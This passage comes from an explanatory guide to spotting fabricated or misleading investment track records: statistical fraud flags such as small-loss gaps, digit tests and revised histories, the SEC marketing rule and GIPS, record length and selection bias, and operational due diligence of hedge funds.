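Smoothing doesn't plausibly explain Sentry's record. To reduce the simulated strategy's volatility from 10.72% to 2.45%, Madoff would have had to spread each month's return evenly over about 19 months. Slow pricing of shares in America's largest companies could not account for that much smoothing.

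Correcting for smoothing has become more important as private assets have spread. Couts, Goncalves and Rossi (2024) developed a newer method in *Unsmoothing Returns of Illiquid Funds* because smoothing invalidates the usual measures of risk and performance. *Evergreen Indexes*, an analysis published in June 2026 by the data company PitchBook, applies such corrections to indexes of evergreen funds, which hold private assets and have no fixed end date. These corrections estimate risk and performance when a record is honest but its prices update slowly, but they do not show whether the assets exist.

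### The shortage of small losses

A manager who is about to report a loss of 0.1% is strongly tempted to value some holdings a little higher. In a $1 billion fund, marking up $50 million of private loans by 2% adds $1 million, which is enough to erase the loss. If many managers do this, small reported losses should be rarer than small reported gains.

An analyst can look for signs of fabrication by sorting returns into narrow bands and comparing the number just below zero with the number predicted by a smooth curve through the other bands. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, did this for hedge funds as a group and found far more small gains than small losses. The gap appeared in live and defunct funds and in funds of all ages, but not in the three months before an audit. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2012), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, note that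 it also vanished when Bollen and Pool combined returns over two months. The gap's absence before audits and in two-month returns suggests that managers had overstated returns briefly and then corrected them.

Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, offer an innocent explanation for the shortage of small reported losses. Databases record returns after fees, and a performance fee reduces gains but not losses. Suppose that before fees, 100 monthly returns are evenly spread between 0 and 0.5%, and another 100 between −0.5% and 0. A 20% fee reduces the gains to between 0 and 0.4%. Now 100 returns lie within 0.4 percentage points above zero, but only 80 lie within 0.4 points below it, so a fifth of the small losses seem to be missing even though nobody has cheated.

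They tested this on funds that charged no performance fee and found no gap until they subtracted a hypothetical fee. When they added fees back to returns, the gap disappeared for funds that trade shares but only shrank for funds with less liquid assets. They also found a large gap in bond and other non-share mutual funds, whose prices they say managers could not manipulate. *Discontinuities in Returns* (2021) adds a related explanation, using regulatory data that separates income from changes in asset prices. The gap came entirely from income. For example, a fund whose assets fall by 0.2% while it collects 0.3% in interest honestly reports a small gain.

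Fees and interest probably don't explain the whole gap, because they continue during the months before an audit, when Bollen and Pool found no gap. Cici, Kempf and Puetz compared the values hedge fund advisers reported for shares they held with market prices, and found that some advisers had deliberately mispriced the shares to push small losses above zero. Honigsberg (2019) used the gap as one of two signs of misreporting, and found that misreporting fell when hedge funds had to disclose more about their governance, compared with funds whose rules had not changed. Dimmock and Gerken found a similar fall after funds registered with the SEC, especially where the local SEC office had more experience with hedge funds. New disclosure rules shouldn't change how fees or interest affect returns, so manipulation probably caused some of the gap.

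The gap is of limited use to an allocator. It shows up clearly when thousands of funds are pooled, but one fund with five years of returns may have only a handful of months near zero. The test should at least use returns before fees.

### Repeated returns and unusual digits

People who make up numbers may repeat themselves or favor certain digits. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) includes several tests for this in a wider set of warning flags. Bilney's (2013) digest of the paper lists returns of exactly zero, too few different returns, recurring pairs of returns and an uneven distribution of the last digit.

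Returns usually come with two decimal places, and in an honest record the last digit should be close to evenly distributed. Over 120 months, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 12 times. Suppose 0 and 5 appear 24 times each and the other eight digits nine times each. The analyst squares each difference from 12, divides by 12 and adds up the results:

2 × (12² ÷ 12) + 8 × (3² ÷ 12) = 24 + 6 = 30

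If the last digits of the returns were evenly distributed, the chi-squared statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so a value of 30 is very unusual. But a manager who rounds returns to the nearest 0.05% would produce an even higher value, and a phone call could establish whether the manager does this.

Repeated returns need more careful interpretation, because a steady fund's returns fall within a narrower range and match more often by chance. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with Sentry's average and volatility should produce about 90 pairs of identical returns in 215 months, while one as volatile as the S&P 500 should produce only about 16. Bollen and Pool used statistical analysis and simulations to decide how unusual a result had to be to count as a flag.

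These tests work best against someone who makes up numbers that look right. Madoff's House 17 computer calculated its trades from real share prices, so the resulting returns may well have had ordinary digit patterns.

### December jumps

Performance fees usually depend on the whole year's return. A manager may therefore hold back some profit as a reserve against later losses, then release it in December if the losses don't come. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik (2011) compared hedge funds' December returns with their average from January to November, after adjusting for risk. They found that December returns were higher, and that the gap was larger where managers had more to gain from inflating returns.

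One good December is weak evidence of fabrication, since markets sometimes rise at the end of the year and some funds revalue private assets then. An analyst should look for repeated December jumps that similar funds don't share.

Madoff's staff also produced the same pattern by topping up accounts that had missed their targets. One such account must have gained about 8% in December 2003, after averaging less than 0.8% a month. Its owner could have noticed the jump without a statistical test, but investors in a feeder fund had no access to other clients' statements.

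### Rewritten histories

Managers sometimes change returns that they reported long ago. An analyst can discover this only by comparing an old copy of the record with a new one. Patton (2016), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, summarizes his published study with Ramadorai and Streatfield, which compared successive copies of hedge fund databases from 2007 to 2011. Of 12,128 funds, 45% had changed at least one past monthly return, and 21% had changed one by at least one percentage point, which is more than the average monthly return of 0.62%.

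Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* points out that early figures are often unaudited estimates, so investors expect small changes. This reasonably explains some revisions, but almost half affected returns more than a year old, and obvious typing errors accounted for less than 2%. Downward revisions were also larger and more common than upward ones, so investors had often seen a better record than the revised one.

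Patton and colleagues describe an anonymous fund that reported a double-digit gain for the last quarter of 2008, when most investors were losing money. A few months later it changed the gain to a large loss. It revised other good results downward in 2009 and closed that year.

Funds that had revised their histories later earned about 0.3 percentage points a month less than those that hadn't, or about 3.6 points a year. Late reporting is a similar warning sign. *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns* (2017) finds that managers tend to delay reporting poor months, sometimes until they can report a better one at the same time. An allocator should save every factsheet with the date it arrived, because a manager can choose numbers that pass all the other tests but cannot change a copy that somebody else has kept.

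### Tests against known cases

To test whether these flags identify dishonest managers, Bollen and Pool collected funds that had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits. Luce (2010), in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*, reports 195 such funds among 8,770 with returns between 1994 and 2008. The researchers separated reporting violations, such as overvaluation and Ponzi schemes, from trading violations, such as insider trading, which need not produce false returns.

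The problem funds triggered almost every flag more often than the others. Among funds with reporting violations, 51% had returns that looked random, compared with 23% of funds without known problems. Bollen and Pool then combined all the flags into one risk score. Almost half of the reporting violators scored higher than 90% of the funds without known problems, according to Bilney.

This is a respectable result for a test that costs almost nothing. The comparison may understate how well the test works, because some of the supposedly clean funds could be undetected frauds, as Bollen says in Vanderbilt University's *How to catch a hedge fund cheater* (2011). But the problem funds include only those that were caught, and a more careful fraud might look better on every test.

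Bilney also notes that cheaters may adapt once they know the flags, but expects many flags to remain useful because they reflect what managers want to achieve. Madoff, for example, could have reported more losing months, but his clients invested with him because he reported so few.

After Madoff, the SEC's enforcement staff adopted a similar approach. Their Aberrational Performance Inquiry screens hedge funds for returns that don't fit the fund's strategy or other benchmarks, according to National Law Review's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Shift to More Proactive Approach*.

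### How many flagged funds are frauds

Suppose an allocator screens 1,000 funds, of which 2% are frauds. The true rate of fraud is unknown, but about 2% of the funds in Bollen and Pool's sample were problem funds. Their combined score suggests that the screen would flag about 50% of the frauds and 10% of the other funds.

Of the 20 frauds, the screen flags 10. Of the 980 honest funds, it flags 98. The share of flagged funds that are frauds is therefore:

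10 ÷ (10 + 98) = 9.3%

A flag makes fraud more than four times as likely as before, but about ten of every eleven flagged funds are honest. The screen also misses 10 frauds, or 1.1% of the 892 funds that pass. The answer depends heavily on how common fraud is:

| Frauds per 1,000 funds | Frauds flagged | Honest funds flagged | Share of flagged funds that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 99 | 4.8% |
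| 20 | 10 | 98 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 25 | 95 | 20.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 35.7% |

A single flag is much weaker evidence of fraud. If 20 funds were frauds, the flag for random-looking returns would pick out about 10 of them along with 225 honest funds, so only 4.3% of the flagged funds would be frauds. Running many tests and treating any failure as a warning is even less reliable. An honest fund with a 10% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has a 65% chance of failing at least one.

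A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the custodian what the fund owns, but not to accuse the manager. Since half the frauds pass the screen, an allocator should also ask about unflagged funds before investing.

### Machine learning

Newer systems combine many flags automatically. Digital-AI-Finance's *AI-Based Detection of Hedge Fund Fraud*, a survey of 105 papers, puts the best reported *F1 score* at about 0.88. This score combines the share of frauds a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect system scores 1.

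This apparent large improvement on Bollen and Pool's results depends on what share of the funds in the test data are frauds. If half are frauds, a system that catches 88% of frauds and wrongly flags 12% of honest funds has an F1 score of 0.88, and 88% of its alarms are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 funds are frauds, it flags about 18 of them along with 118 honest funds. Only 13% of its alarms are then correct, and its F1 score falls to 0.23.

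Training data are also scarce. Osterrieder (2025), in *Review of AI-Based Detection Methods*, counts only 50 to 100 confirmed hedge fund frauds, and these include very different schemes. A system trained on Ponzi schemes may miss a manager who overvalues real loans. Osterrieder favors models built from decision trees, partly because their alarms can be explained. An alarm might be traced, for instance, to a serial correlation far above that of similar funds and an auditor that regulators have sanctioned twice.

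Newer methods may add most by using information from outside the returns, such as the auditor's history. In *Strategic (Inconsistent) Disclosures and Sophisticated Investors*, Liu, Madsen and Zhou (2025) compared the descriptions that hedge fund advisers must give their investors with other public sources. They found that 40% of the descriptions left out or played down information about operational and investment risks. An allocator can make the same comparison for a single fund by reading its description alongside the other public sources.

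## Checking how a record was compiled and how much skill it shows

A manager can mislead investors using only real returns, by choosing which accounts, dates and fees to include. Even a complete and honest record may reflect luck more than skill, especially if it is short.

### Two ways to calculate a return

*Gross* returns are measured before the manager's fees, and *net* returns are what investors keep after them. The manager must also decide how to treat money that investors add or withdraw. A *time-weighted* return compounds the returns of successive periods, ignoring how much money the fund held in each. A *money-weighted* return, or internal rate of return (IRR), is the single rate at which investors' payments, given their timing, would have grown to what they ended up with, so periods when the fund held more money count for more.

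The two can differ widely. For example, a fund might open with $1 million and gain 50% in its first year. Investors then add $8.5 million, bringing it to $10 million, and it loses 20% in its second year.

Time-weighted: √(1.5 × 0.8) − 1 = 9.5% a year

Money-weighted: 1 × (1 + r)² + 8.5 × (1 + r) = 8, so r = −14.5% a year

Investors put in $9.5 million and have $8 million left, yet the fund can truthfully report a time-weighted gain of 9.5% a year. That figure is the fairer test of a manager who cannot control when clients add money, but the money-weighted figure is a better guide to how the clients did.

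Private equity managers usually show IRRs, because they decide when to call for investors' money. This also lets them raise the IRR by borrowing first and calling for the money later. If a fund borrows $100 million to buy a company, collects the money from investors a year later and sells the company for $150 million three years after buying it, the IRR is 14.5% measured from the purchase but 22.5% measured from the date investors paid (ignoring interest). An allocator should ask which date the manager used.

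### Which accounts are in the record

Many managers run several accounts with the same strategy. A *composite* combines their returns, giving larger accounts more weight.

| Account | Assets at start of year ($m) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12% |
| B | 30 | 6% |
| C | 10 | −15% |
| Composite of all three | 100 | 7.5% |
| Composite without C | 90 | 10% |

If client C leaves at the end of the year, dropping the account from the history raises the reported return by 2.5 percentage points. Showing only account A raises it by 4.5 points. In either case, every remaining number would still match the custodian's records.

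A manager can also make one account look good at the expense of the others. Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) describes an SEC case from June 2025 against an adviser who placed trades first and assigned them to accounts afterward. For 18 months he gave a disproportionate share of the profitable trades to himself, his family and his firm, and unprofitable ones to 78 other client accounts. The favored accounts would have had excellent and genuine returns. In a composite of all the accounts, the other clients' losses would have offset the transferred gains.

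### The SEC marketing rule

The SEC adopted its current rule on advisers' advertising in December 2020, and firms have had to comply since November 2022. The text in the Federal Register (2021) sets conditions for each kind of performance:

| Performance shown | Condition |
|---|---|
| Gross | Net performance at least as prominent, for the same period and by the same method |
| Any portfolio except a private fund | Results for one, five and ten years, or since the start if shorter |
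| Accounts with a similar strategy | All of them, unless omitting some does not materially raise the result |
| Part of a portfolio | The whole portfolio's results, or an offer to provide them |
| Hypothetical | Procedures to make sure it is relevant to its audience, plus its assumptions and risks |

*Hypothetical performance* means returns that none of the adviser's portfolios earned, such as targets and the results of testing a strategy on past prices. The rule also bans showing results for unfairly chosen periods and making factual claims that the adviser could not substantiate if the SEC asked. Advisers may not suggest that the SEC has approved or reviewed their performance figures.

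The rule gives hedge fund investors limited protection. Private funds do not have to show the one-, five- and ten-year results. The rule does not count a hypothetical record shown one-on-one to a private fund investor as advertising. It also covers only advisers who must register with the SEC, which generally excludes those who manage only private funds and have less than $150 million. A new manager can therefore pass AIMA's break-even size of $82.9 million and still be outside the rule, although the general laws against fraud apply to everyone.

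Registered advisers must keep records that show how they calculated advertised returns, and an allocator can ask for them. Advisers must also report on Form ADV whether their advertisements include hypothetical performance or results from another firm, so an allocator can compare those answers with the pitch.

#### Staff guidance since 2024

SEC staff publish answers to common questions about the rule. The answers have no legal force, but advisers follow them because they indicate what the staff would pursue. In the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2021), last updated in January 2026, the staff object to comparing a gross IRR that starts when a fund borrows with a net IRR that starts when investors pay. The different starting dates could make the net return look higher than the gross one.

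Since March 2025, SEC staff have allowed an adviser to show the gross return of part of a portfolio, such as its best investment, without the net return, if the whole portfolio's gross and net returns are at least as prominent and cover the entire period. They also allow this for figures such as volatility and the Sharpe ratio. A fund that earns 10% before fees with 10% volatility, when cash pays 4%, has a gross Sharpe ratio of 0.6. A flat 2% fee reduces it to 0.4, but the adviser can still show the 0.6 as long as it labels the figure as gross.

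The SEC staff's January 2026 answers concern advisers who plan to charge new clients more than old ones. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said such advisers must deduct the higher fee from the returns they show. The staff now say that whether they must do so depends on the circumstances, including what the adviser discloses. The law firm McGuireWoods describes this as potential flexibility. If early clients paid 0.5% a year and new ones will pay 2%, a 10% gross return becomes 9.5% or 8%. Over ten years, $1 million would grow to $2.48 million or $2.16 million. An investor should subtract the fee it will pay from the gross return.

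Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the SEC has also allowed brokers to show projected results.

#### Enforcement

The first case under the rule was against Titan, a New York firm that offered investment strategies through a phone app. The SEC (2023) found that Titan advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a crypto strategy by assuming that its first three weeks of performance would repeat for a year. With compounding, a gain of about 21% every three weeks comes to roughly 2,700% over a year. Titan paid an $850,000 penalty and gave up another $192,454, without admitting or denying the findings.

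Most later penalties were smaller. Nine advisers paid a combined $850,000 in September 2023, according to the law firm Dorsey, and five more paid a total of $200,000 in April 2024, according to the SEC (2024). All five had put hypothetical performance on public websites without the required procedures. According to BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Hypothetical Performance* (2024), four of them paid $20,000 to $30,000 each, and the fifth had also made false claims about its performance and could not substantiate its figures. An adviser charging 1% earns $30,000 a year from a $3 million client, so fines of this size are a mild deterrent.

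Enforcement has continued under the SEC's new leadership. In September 2025 an adviser paid $75,000 after advertising that it refused all conflicts of interest while disclosing some elsewhere. But Sidley counts just over 90 actions of all kinds against advisers and their representatives in the 2025 fiscal year, down from more than 130 the year before. The SEC also lost about 15% of its enforcement staff. With so few cases, investors can infer little from a manager's clean record with the SEC about whether anyone has checked the advertised returns.

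#### Futures managers

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) generally requires managers who trade futures for clients to give prospective clients up to five years of results, including the worst month and the largest fall from a peak. Hypothetical results must carry a set warning that they benefit from hindsight. The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, generally bans hypothetical results for a trading program once it has three months of real ones. Managers can avoid many of these requirements by dealing only with wealthy or professional clients.

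### Records from a former employer

The SEC allows a trader who leaves a large firm to start a fund to advertise the results earned there if the people mainly responsible for those results manage accounts at the new firm, the old and new accounts are similar enough, and the advertisement makes clear that the results came from elsewhere. The trader must also include all the accounts managed in much the same way, unless leaving some out would not materially raise the advertised returns.

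CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) sets a stricter test. Substantially all the decision makers must have moved to the new firm, the decision process must remain largely intact and independent, and the new firm must have records that support the returns. If there was a gap between the two jobs, the new firm must show the periods before and after it separately.

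Getting the records is often the hardest part of the check, because they usually belong to the trader's former employer. The trader may also have managed a share of the firm's capital rather than a separate fund, so the return depends on how that capital is measured. If the firm set aside $200 million and the trader typically used $100 million, a $20 million profit is a 10% return on the first amount and a 20% return on the second. An allocator should ask the former employer which figure it used, whether others helped make the decisions, and who set the risk limits.

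### What GIPS verification establishes

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary rules published by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A firm can claim to follow them only if it does so for all its business. It must start by showing five years of compliant results, or its whole history if that is shorter, and build up to ten years.

The standards address most of the tricks above. Closed accounts must stay in a composite's history, so the manager in the earlier example could not drop client C. Firms may not join real returns to hypothetical ones. They also may not annualize a return for less than a year, a rule that would have barred Titan's 2,700% figure. They must use time-weighted returns unless they control when money comes in and the portfolio has a feature such as a fixed life or many illiquid assets. Any benchmark must include dividends,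 because a fund that collects them can easily beat an index that leaves them out.

A firm can pay an independent *verifier* to check its compliance. The verifier tests whether the firm has suitable policies for building composites and calculating returns, and applies them throughout the business. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* states that verification gives no assurance about any particular performance report. The verifier may check a sample of accounts, which need not include any from the composite that interests the investor.

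For that, the firm needs a *performance examination*, which tests one composite or fund. The verifier must cover the entire period, though it may sample the accounts in a composite. In both procedures, it must check that independent documents, where they exist, support the holdings, income and cash flows of the accounts it selects. An allocator should ask for the examination report and find out whether the verifier got the bank's statements directly from the bank. If the manager supplied forged statements, the verifier may only be checking that invented returns were calculated correctly.

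The wording of a manager's claim can be a warning. For example, CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Verifiers When Verifying Fiduciary Managers* (2025) bars those managers from describing a specific composite as "verified".

### How long a record must be

Once an investor trusts the returns, the remaining problem is to separate skill from luck. Suppose a fund beats cash by an average of m a year, with volatility s, and each year's result is independent of the others. Over T years, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the measured average falls to s ÷ √T. The *t-statistic* compares the average with that uncertainty:

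t = m ÷ (s ÷ √T) = (m ÷ s) × √T = Sharpe ratio × √T

A fund whose true average is no better than cash has only about a 2% chance of a t-statistic above 2, so analysts often use 2 as a threshold. Rearranging the formula gives the years needed to reach it:

T = (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

This is how long it takes with average luck. About half of the managers with a given Sharpe ratio will still be below 2 at that point, so the last column shows how long it takes for 80% of them to reach 2.

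| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 2 with average luck | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Sharpe ratio in the first row is roughly that of the S&P 500 during Fairfield Sentry's years. The fund whose 2% fee cut its Sharpe ratio from 0.6 to 0.4 needs 11 years to reach the threshold on its gross returns, but 25 years on its net returns.

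The investors in AIMA's survey wanted a record of 1.27 years on average. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, a fund would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, which very few funds sustain. Using monthly returns instead of annual ones doesn't raise the t-statistic, because there are 12 times as many observations but the monthly Sharpe ratio is √12 times smaller.

A high t-statistic doesn't prove skill, because an index fund's returns above cash should also produce one over a long enough period. To test for skill, an analyst should subtract the return of a benchmark with similar risks and calculate the t-statistic of what is left.

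The formula can also make strategies with rare, large losses look far better than they are. A manager who sells insurance against market crashes might earn 0.5% above cash in most months but have a 1% chance each month of losing 49.5%. On average, this strategy earns nothing above cash. Yet the manager has a 62% chance of going four years without a losing month, which would produce an enormous t-statistic. Smoothing returns causes a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example, it raised a Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.74, which would shorten the apparent wait from 16 years to about seven.

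Invented returns can pass easily too. Sentry's give a t-statistic of about 10.

### The best of a thousand accounts

The 2% chance of passing by luck applies to one account picked in advance. Investors more often hear about an account because it has done well.

Over one year, √T is 1, so an account's measured Sharpe ratio is also its t-statistic. If the account has no skill, the figure varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The chance that it exceeds 3.2 is roughly 0.07%. With 1,000 independent accounts, the chance that at least one does so is:

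1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 50%

The best of 1,000 unskilled accounts will typically show a one-year Sharpe ratio of about 3.2, which is higher than the ratio of Madoff's invented returns. Longer records reduce this effect, because the standard deviation of the accounts' annualized Sharpe ratios falls to 1 ÷ √T over T years.

| Unskilled accounts | Best after 1 year | Best after 3 years | Best after 5 years |
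|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

These figures assume that the accounts are independent. A thousand accounts that all own the same technology shares amount to far fewer separate attempts, so the best of them would stand out less. Measuring volatility from only 12 monthly returns makes the best account stand out more, since some accounts will look steady by chance.

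The winner may still have some skill. Suppose managers' true Sharpe ratios average zero and vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. After one year, luck contributes four times as much as skill to the variance of their results. An investor should expect a manager's true Sharpe ratio to be a fifth of the measured one, or 0.64 for a manager who shows 3.2. After four years, luck and skill contribute equally, and the fraction rises to half. So a good record is some evidence of skill, but an investor who expects equally good results in the future will usually be disappointed.

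### Incubation and backfill

Firms can create this kind of selection deliberately. In *incubation*, a firm starts several small funds with its own money, waits, and opens only the successful ones to the public. If it starts ten funds with 10% volatility and unskilled managers, the best should beat cash by about 15% in the first year. Richard Evans found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010) that incubated US mutual funds beat others by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, but that this advantage disappeared once they opened to the public.

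The marketing rule and GIPS only partly prevent this. Under the SEC's rule, an adviser's own accounts count as portfolios, so it should not hide failed accounts that followed the same strategy, but it need not mention different strategies that failed. GIPS firms must give prospective clients a list of their composites on request, and discontinued composites stay on it for at least five years. An allocator can count some of the failures from this list. However, the list of private funds may leave out closed funds, and composites need not include accounts that pay no fees. A firm's own test accounts often pay none.

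*Backfill* produces a similar bias in hedge fund databases. Reporting is voluntary, so a manager can wait for a good year, join the database and then supply the earlier returns. A fund that started badly may never join. William Fung and David Hsieh estimated in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds* (2000) that backfill raised the average hedge fund's return by about 1.4 percentage points a year. Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha found in *Hedge Funds: Risk and Return* (2005) that backfilled returns were more than five points a year higher than returns reported at the time. The second number is larger partly because it is the gap between the two kinds of return, while the first is the effect of backfill on an average that includes both.

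An allocator comparing a new fund with a database average should therefore ask when each fund began reporting, and ignore anything earlier.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for selection in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). Instead of comparing a record with zero, they compare it with the best result that luck alone should produce after the same number of attempts. They also adjust for lopsided returns and extreme months:

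Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × S + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × S²)]

S is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, S₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, and n is the number of periods. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Φ converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 100%.

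For example, a researcher tests 100 versions of a strategy on five years of monthly prices and presents the best, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Judged as a single attempt, it would have a confidence level of 99.9%, above the 95% minimum that researchers usually want. But the table above gives 1.1 as the best of 100 unskilled accounts after five years. Measured against 1.1, the confidence level is about 79% if the returns follow a bell curve. If they instead have a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, it falls to 74%.

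This method is limited because outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. A hundred versions that differ only slightly might amount to ten independent ones, which would raise the 79% to about 96%. A researcher who makes a thousand attempts but reports only ten gets too favorable a result. The correction is most useful to a firm that logs every test, or to an allocator who can see the log.

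An allocator without a log can count only the returns earned after it first notices the manager, because nobody could have selected the manager for returns that had not happened yet. This is slow, since a manager with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four more years to reach a t-statistic of 2. By then the fund may have closed to new money, and the allocator would have missed the first two or three years, when Aggarwal and Jorion found that new hedge funds did best.

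## Checking the firm and its assets: operational due diligence step by step

A longer record may show a manager's skill, but it can't show that the assets exist or that no single person could take them. Investors check both through *operational due diligence* (ODD), which covers a manager's people, controls, service providers and assets rather than its investment strategy. According to *Preparing for ODD*, a guide from the Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), reviewers first read documents, then visit the manager, and finally check what they learned with other people.

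Some allocators hire an outside firm for this. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) examined 444 reports that one such firm wrote on hedge funds between 2003 and 2008. A typical report was 100 to 200 pages long, took four to eight weeks and cost the client $12,500. An investor who puts $10 million into a fund charging 2% a year pays more than $12,500 in management fees in the first month.

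The working times below are rough estimates for a simple hedge fund, and several steps can run at once.

| Step | Working time | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and questionnaire | 2–4 days | Figures that differ between documents |
| Background checks | 1–3 weeks, mostly waiting | A lawsuit the manager did not mention |
| Site visit | 1 day plus travel | Staff cannot show a recent trade on screen |
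| Cash controls | Half a day | One person can pay money to a new account |
| Valuation | 1–2 days | Nobody tests the manager's prices |
| Calls to service providers | 1 hour each | The manager refuses contact |
| Direct confirmation | 1–3 weeks, mostly waiting | The reply comes through the manager |
| References | Half an hour each | Former investors are off limits |
| Written decision | 1–2 days | A serious risk accepted without a reason |
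| Monitoring | A few days a year | An unexplained change of auditor |

### Documents and background checks

The reviewer starts with the fund's legal documents, accounts, policies and answers to a long questionnaire. AIMA (2025) added more than 100 questions to its standard version, including a module on private markets, but reorganized it so that most managers answer fewer than before. SBAI's *Operational Due Diligence Practices Survey* (2024) covers 44 institutions with more than $2 trillion. Of these, 59% wrote their own questionnaire, while 18% relied on whatever the manager provided.

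A questionnaire records what the manager claims. AIMA's *Due Diligence Questionnaires* describes it as an early step that helps investors cross-check other sources. A dishonest manager can still fill it in, so the reviewer looks for answers that don't fit together. SBAI's guide accidentally provides an example. Its imaginary firm lists 22 people by office and 26 by function, but the printed total for the list by function is 24. In a real questionnaire, the most likely cause would be an out-of-date table, but the reviewer should still ask. The firm has also gone from nine portfolio managers to five while its total stayed the same, and a reader would need the previous year's figures to notice.

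Background checks cover education, past jobs, court and regulatory records, and press reports. The due diligence firm that Brown and colleagues studied had managers sign a form with yes-or-no questions about past legal and regulatory trouble, then compared the answers with outside records. It found misrepresentations at 21% of funds, mostly about lawsuits. About 6% of funds admitted some problems but left out others, and 9% denied having any.

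Past trouble alone is weak evidence against a manager. In the sample, 41% of funds had some, and those funds averaged $522 million in assets, compared with $282 million for the rest. Larger firms probably attract more lawsuits. A false denial is more worrying, because the manager has chosen to mislead an investor about something others can look up. The check also finds only misconduct that somebody recorded, and Madoff's background would have impressed most reviewers.

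On matters other than past trouble, 28% of funds made statements that were incorrect or that the firm could not verify. Altogether, 42% had at least one of the two kinds of problem. These rates may not apply to hedge funds in general, because clients chose which funds to investigate.

### The site visit and cash controls

Reviewers visit the firm to check whether it has the staff and systems it has described. They ask to see how a trade moves from order to settlement, and how staff check their records against the broker's and approve payments. SBAI recommends doing this on the live system with recent examples. In its survey, 60% of allocators visited new managers or sent a consultant, and 7% did not visit.

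People also make mistakes in conversation that they would not make in writing. In about 21% of the reports that Brown and colleagues read, a manager told the investigators something that written records contradicted. One manager overstated the firm's assets by more than $300 million. Some of these errors were surely innocent, but a reviewer can't tell which without checking.

The main weakness of a visit is that the manager can prepare for it. Anyone who toured Madoff's House 5 saw a real brokerage with real trades. The reviewer should therefore choose which trade and payment to follow, and announce the choice only on the day of the visit.

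Following a payment also helps test the *cash controls*, which determine who can move the fund's money. Requiring two signatures adds little protection if one signer works for the other. A better arrangement requires one signature from the manager and one from an independent firm, usually the administrator. Only 25% of the funds in the 444 reports had this arrangement. Controls can also limit where money goes, for instance by letting the prime broker send cash only to the fund's own bank account.

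In 16% of cases, the fund and its administrator described the signature rules differently. The reviewer should get the current rules from the bank. Even good rules fail if the second signatory approves everything, so the reviewer should also ask the administrator when it last questioned a payment.

These controls also protect against outsiders. Cambridge Associates, an investment consultancy, reviews 200 to 300 private fund managers a year. Its *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026), which draws on managers' questionnaires, warns that criminals are getting better at tricking staff into sending payments, and advises reviewers to ask how the manager would respond to an attempt.

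### Who chooses the prices

Because a fund can overstate assets it really owns, the reviewer needs to know where each price comes from and who can change it.

Cassar and Gerakos (2009), in *Hedge Funds*, used reports from the same investigation firm to compare pricing arrangements at 260 funds. Serial correlation, one sign of smoothed returns, averaged 0.33 where the manager set prices and 0.14 where prices came from an exchange. Funds that used dealers' quotes showed almost as much smoothing as those that set their own prices, possibly because a manager can ask several dealers for quotes and use the most convenient one.

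Most of this smoothing probably comes from private assets rather than manipulation. Strategy and portfolio explained 14% to 24% of the differences in smoothing between funds, and pricing controls explained another 4% to 9%. Having a well-regarded auditor or administrator made no measurable difference, so a reviewer will learn more by asking who chooses the prices than by looking at the reputation of those firms.

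For listed shares, the reviewer can compare the manager's values with closing prices. The check is worth making because Cici, Kempf and Puetz found that hedge fund advisers' values differed from those prices for about 7% of positions. For private assets, past sales give the best test. If a manager valued a loan at $10 million in March and sold it for $7 million in May, the March figure was probably too high. One such sale could be bad luck, but most of a manager's sales should not be far below the last valuation.

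An outside valuer can help, but private equity and venture capital managers are the least likely to hire one, according to Cambridge Associates. SBAI published new standards in 2025 for valuing hard-to-sell assets (Alston & Bird, *SBAI Introduces New Standards and Accompanying Guidance on Valuing Illiquid Assets*, 2025).

### Levels of administrator service

Two funds can both employ a well-known administrator and get very different protection from it.

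| What the administrator does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the manager's positions at the manager's prices | Arithmetic errors | Invented assets, false prices |
| Finds prices itself but takes positions from the manager | False prices for traded assets | Invented assets |
| Gets positions from the broker or custodian but takes prices from the manager | Invented assets | False prices |
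| Gets both positions and prices independently | Most false entries for traded assets | Hidden debts, false values for private assets |

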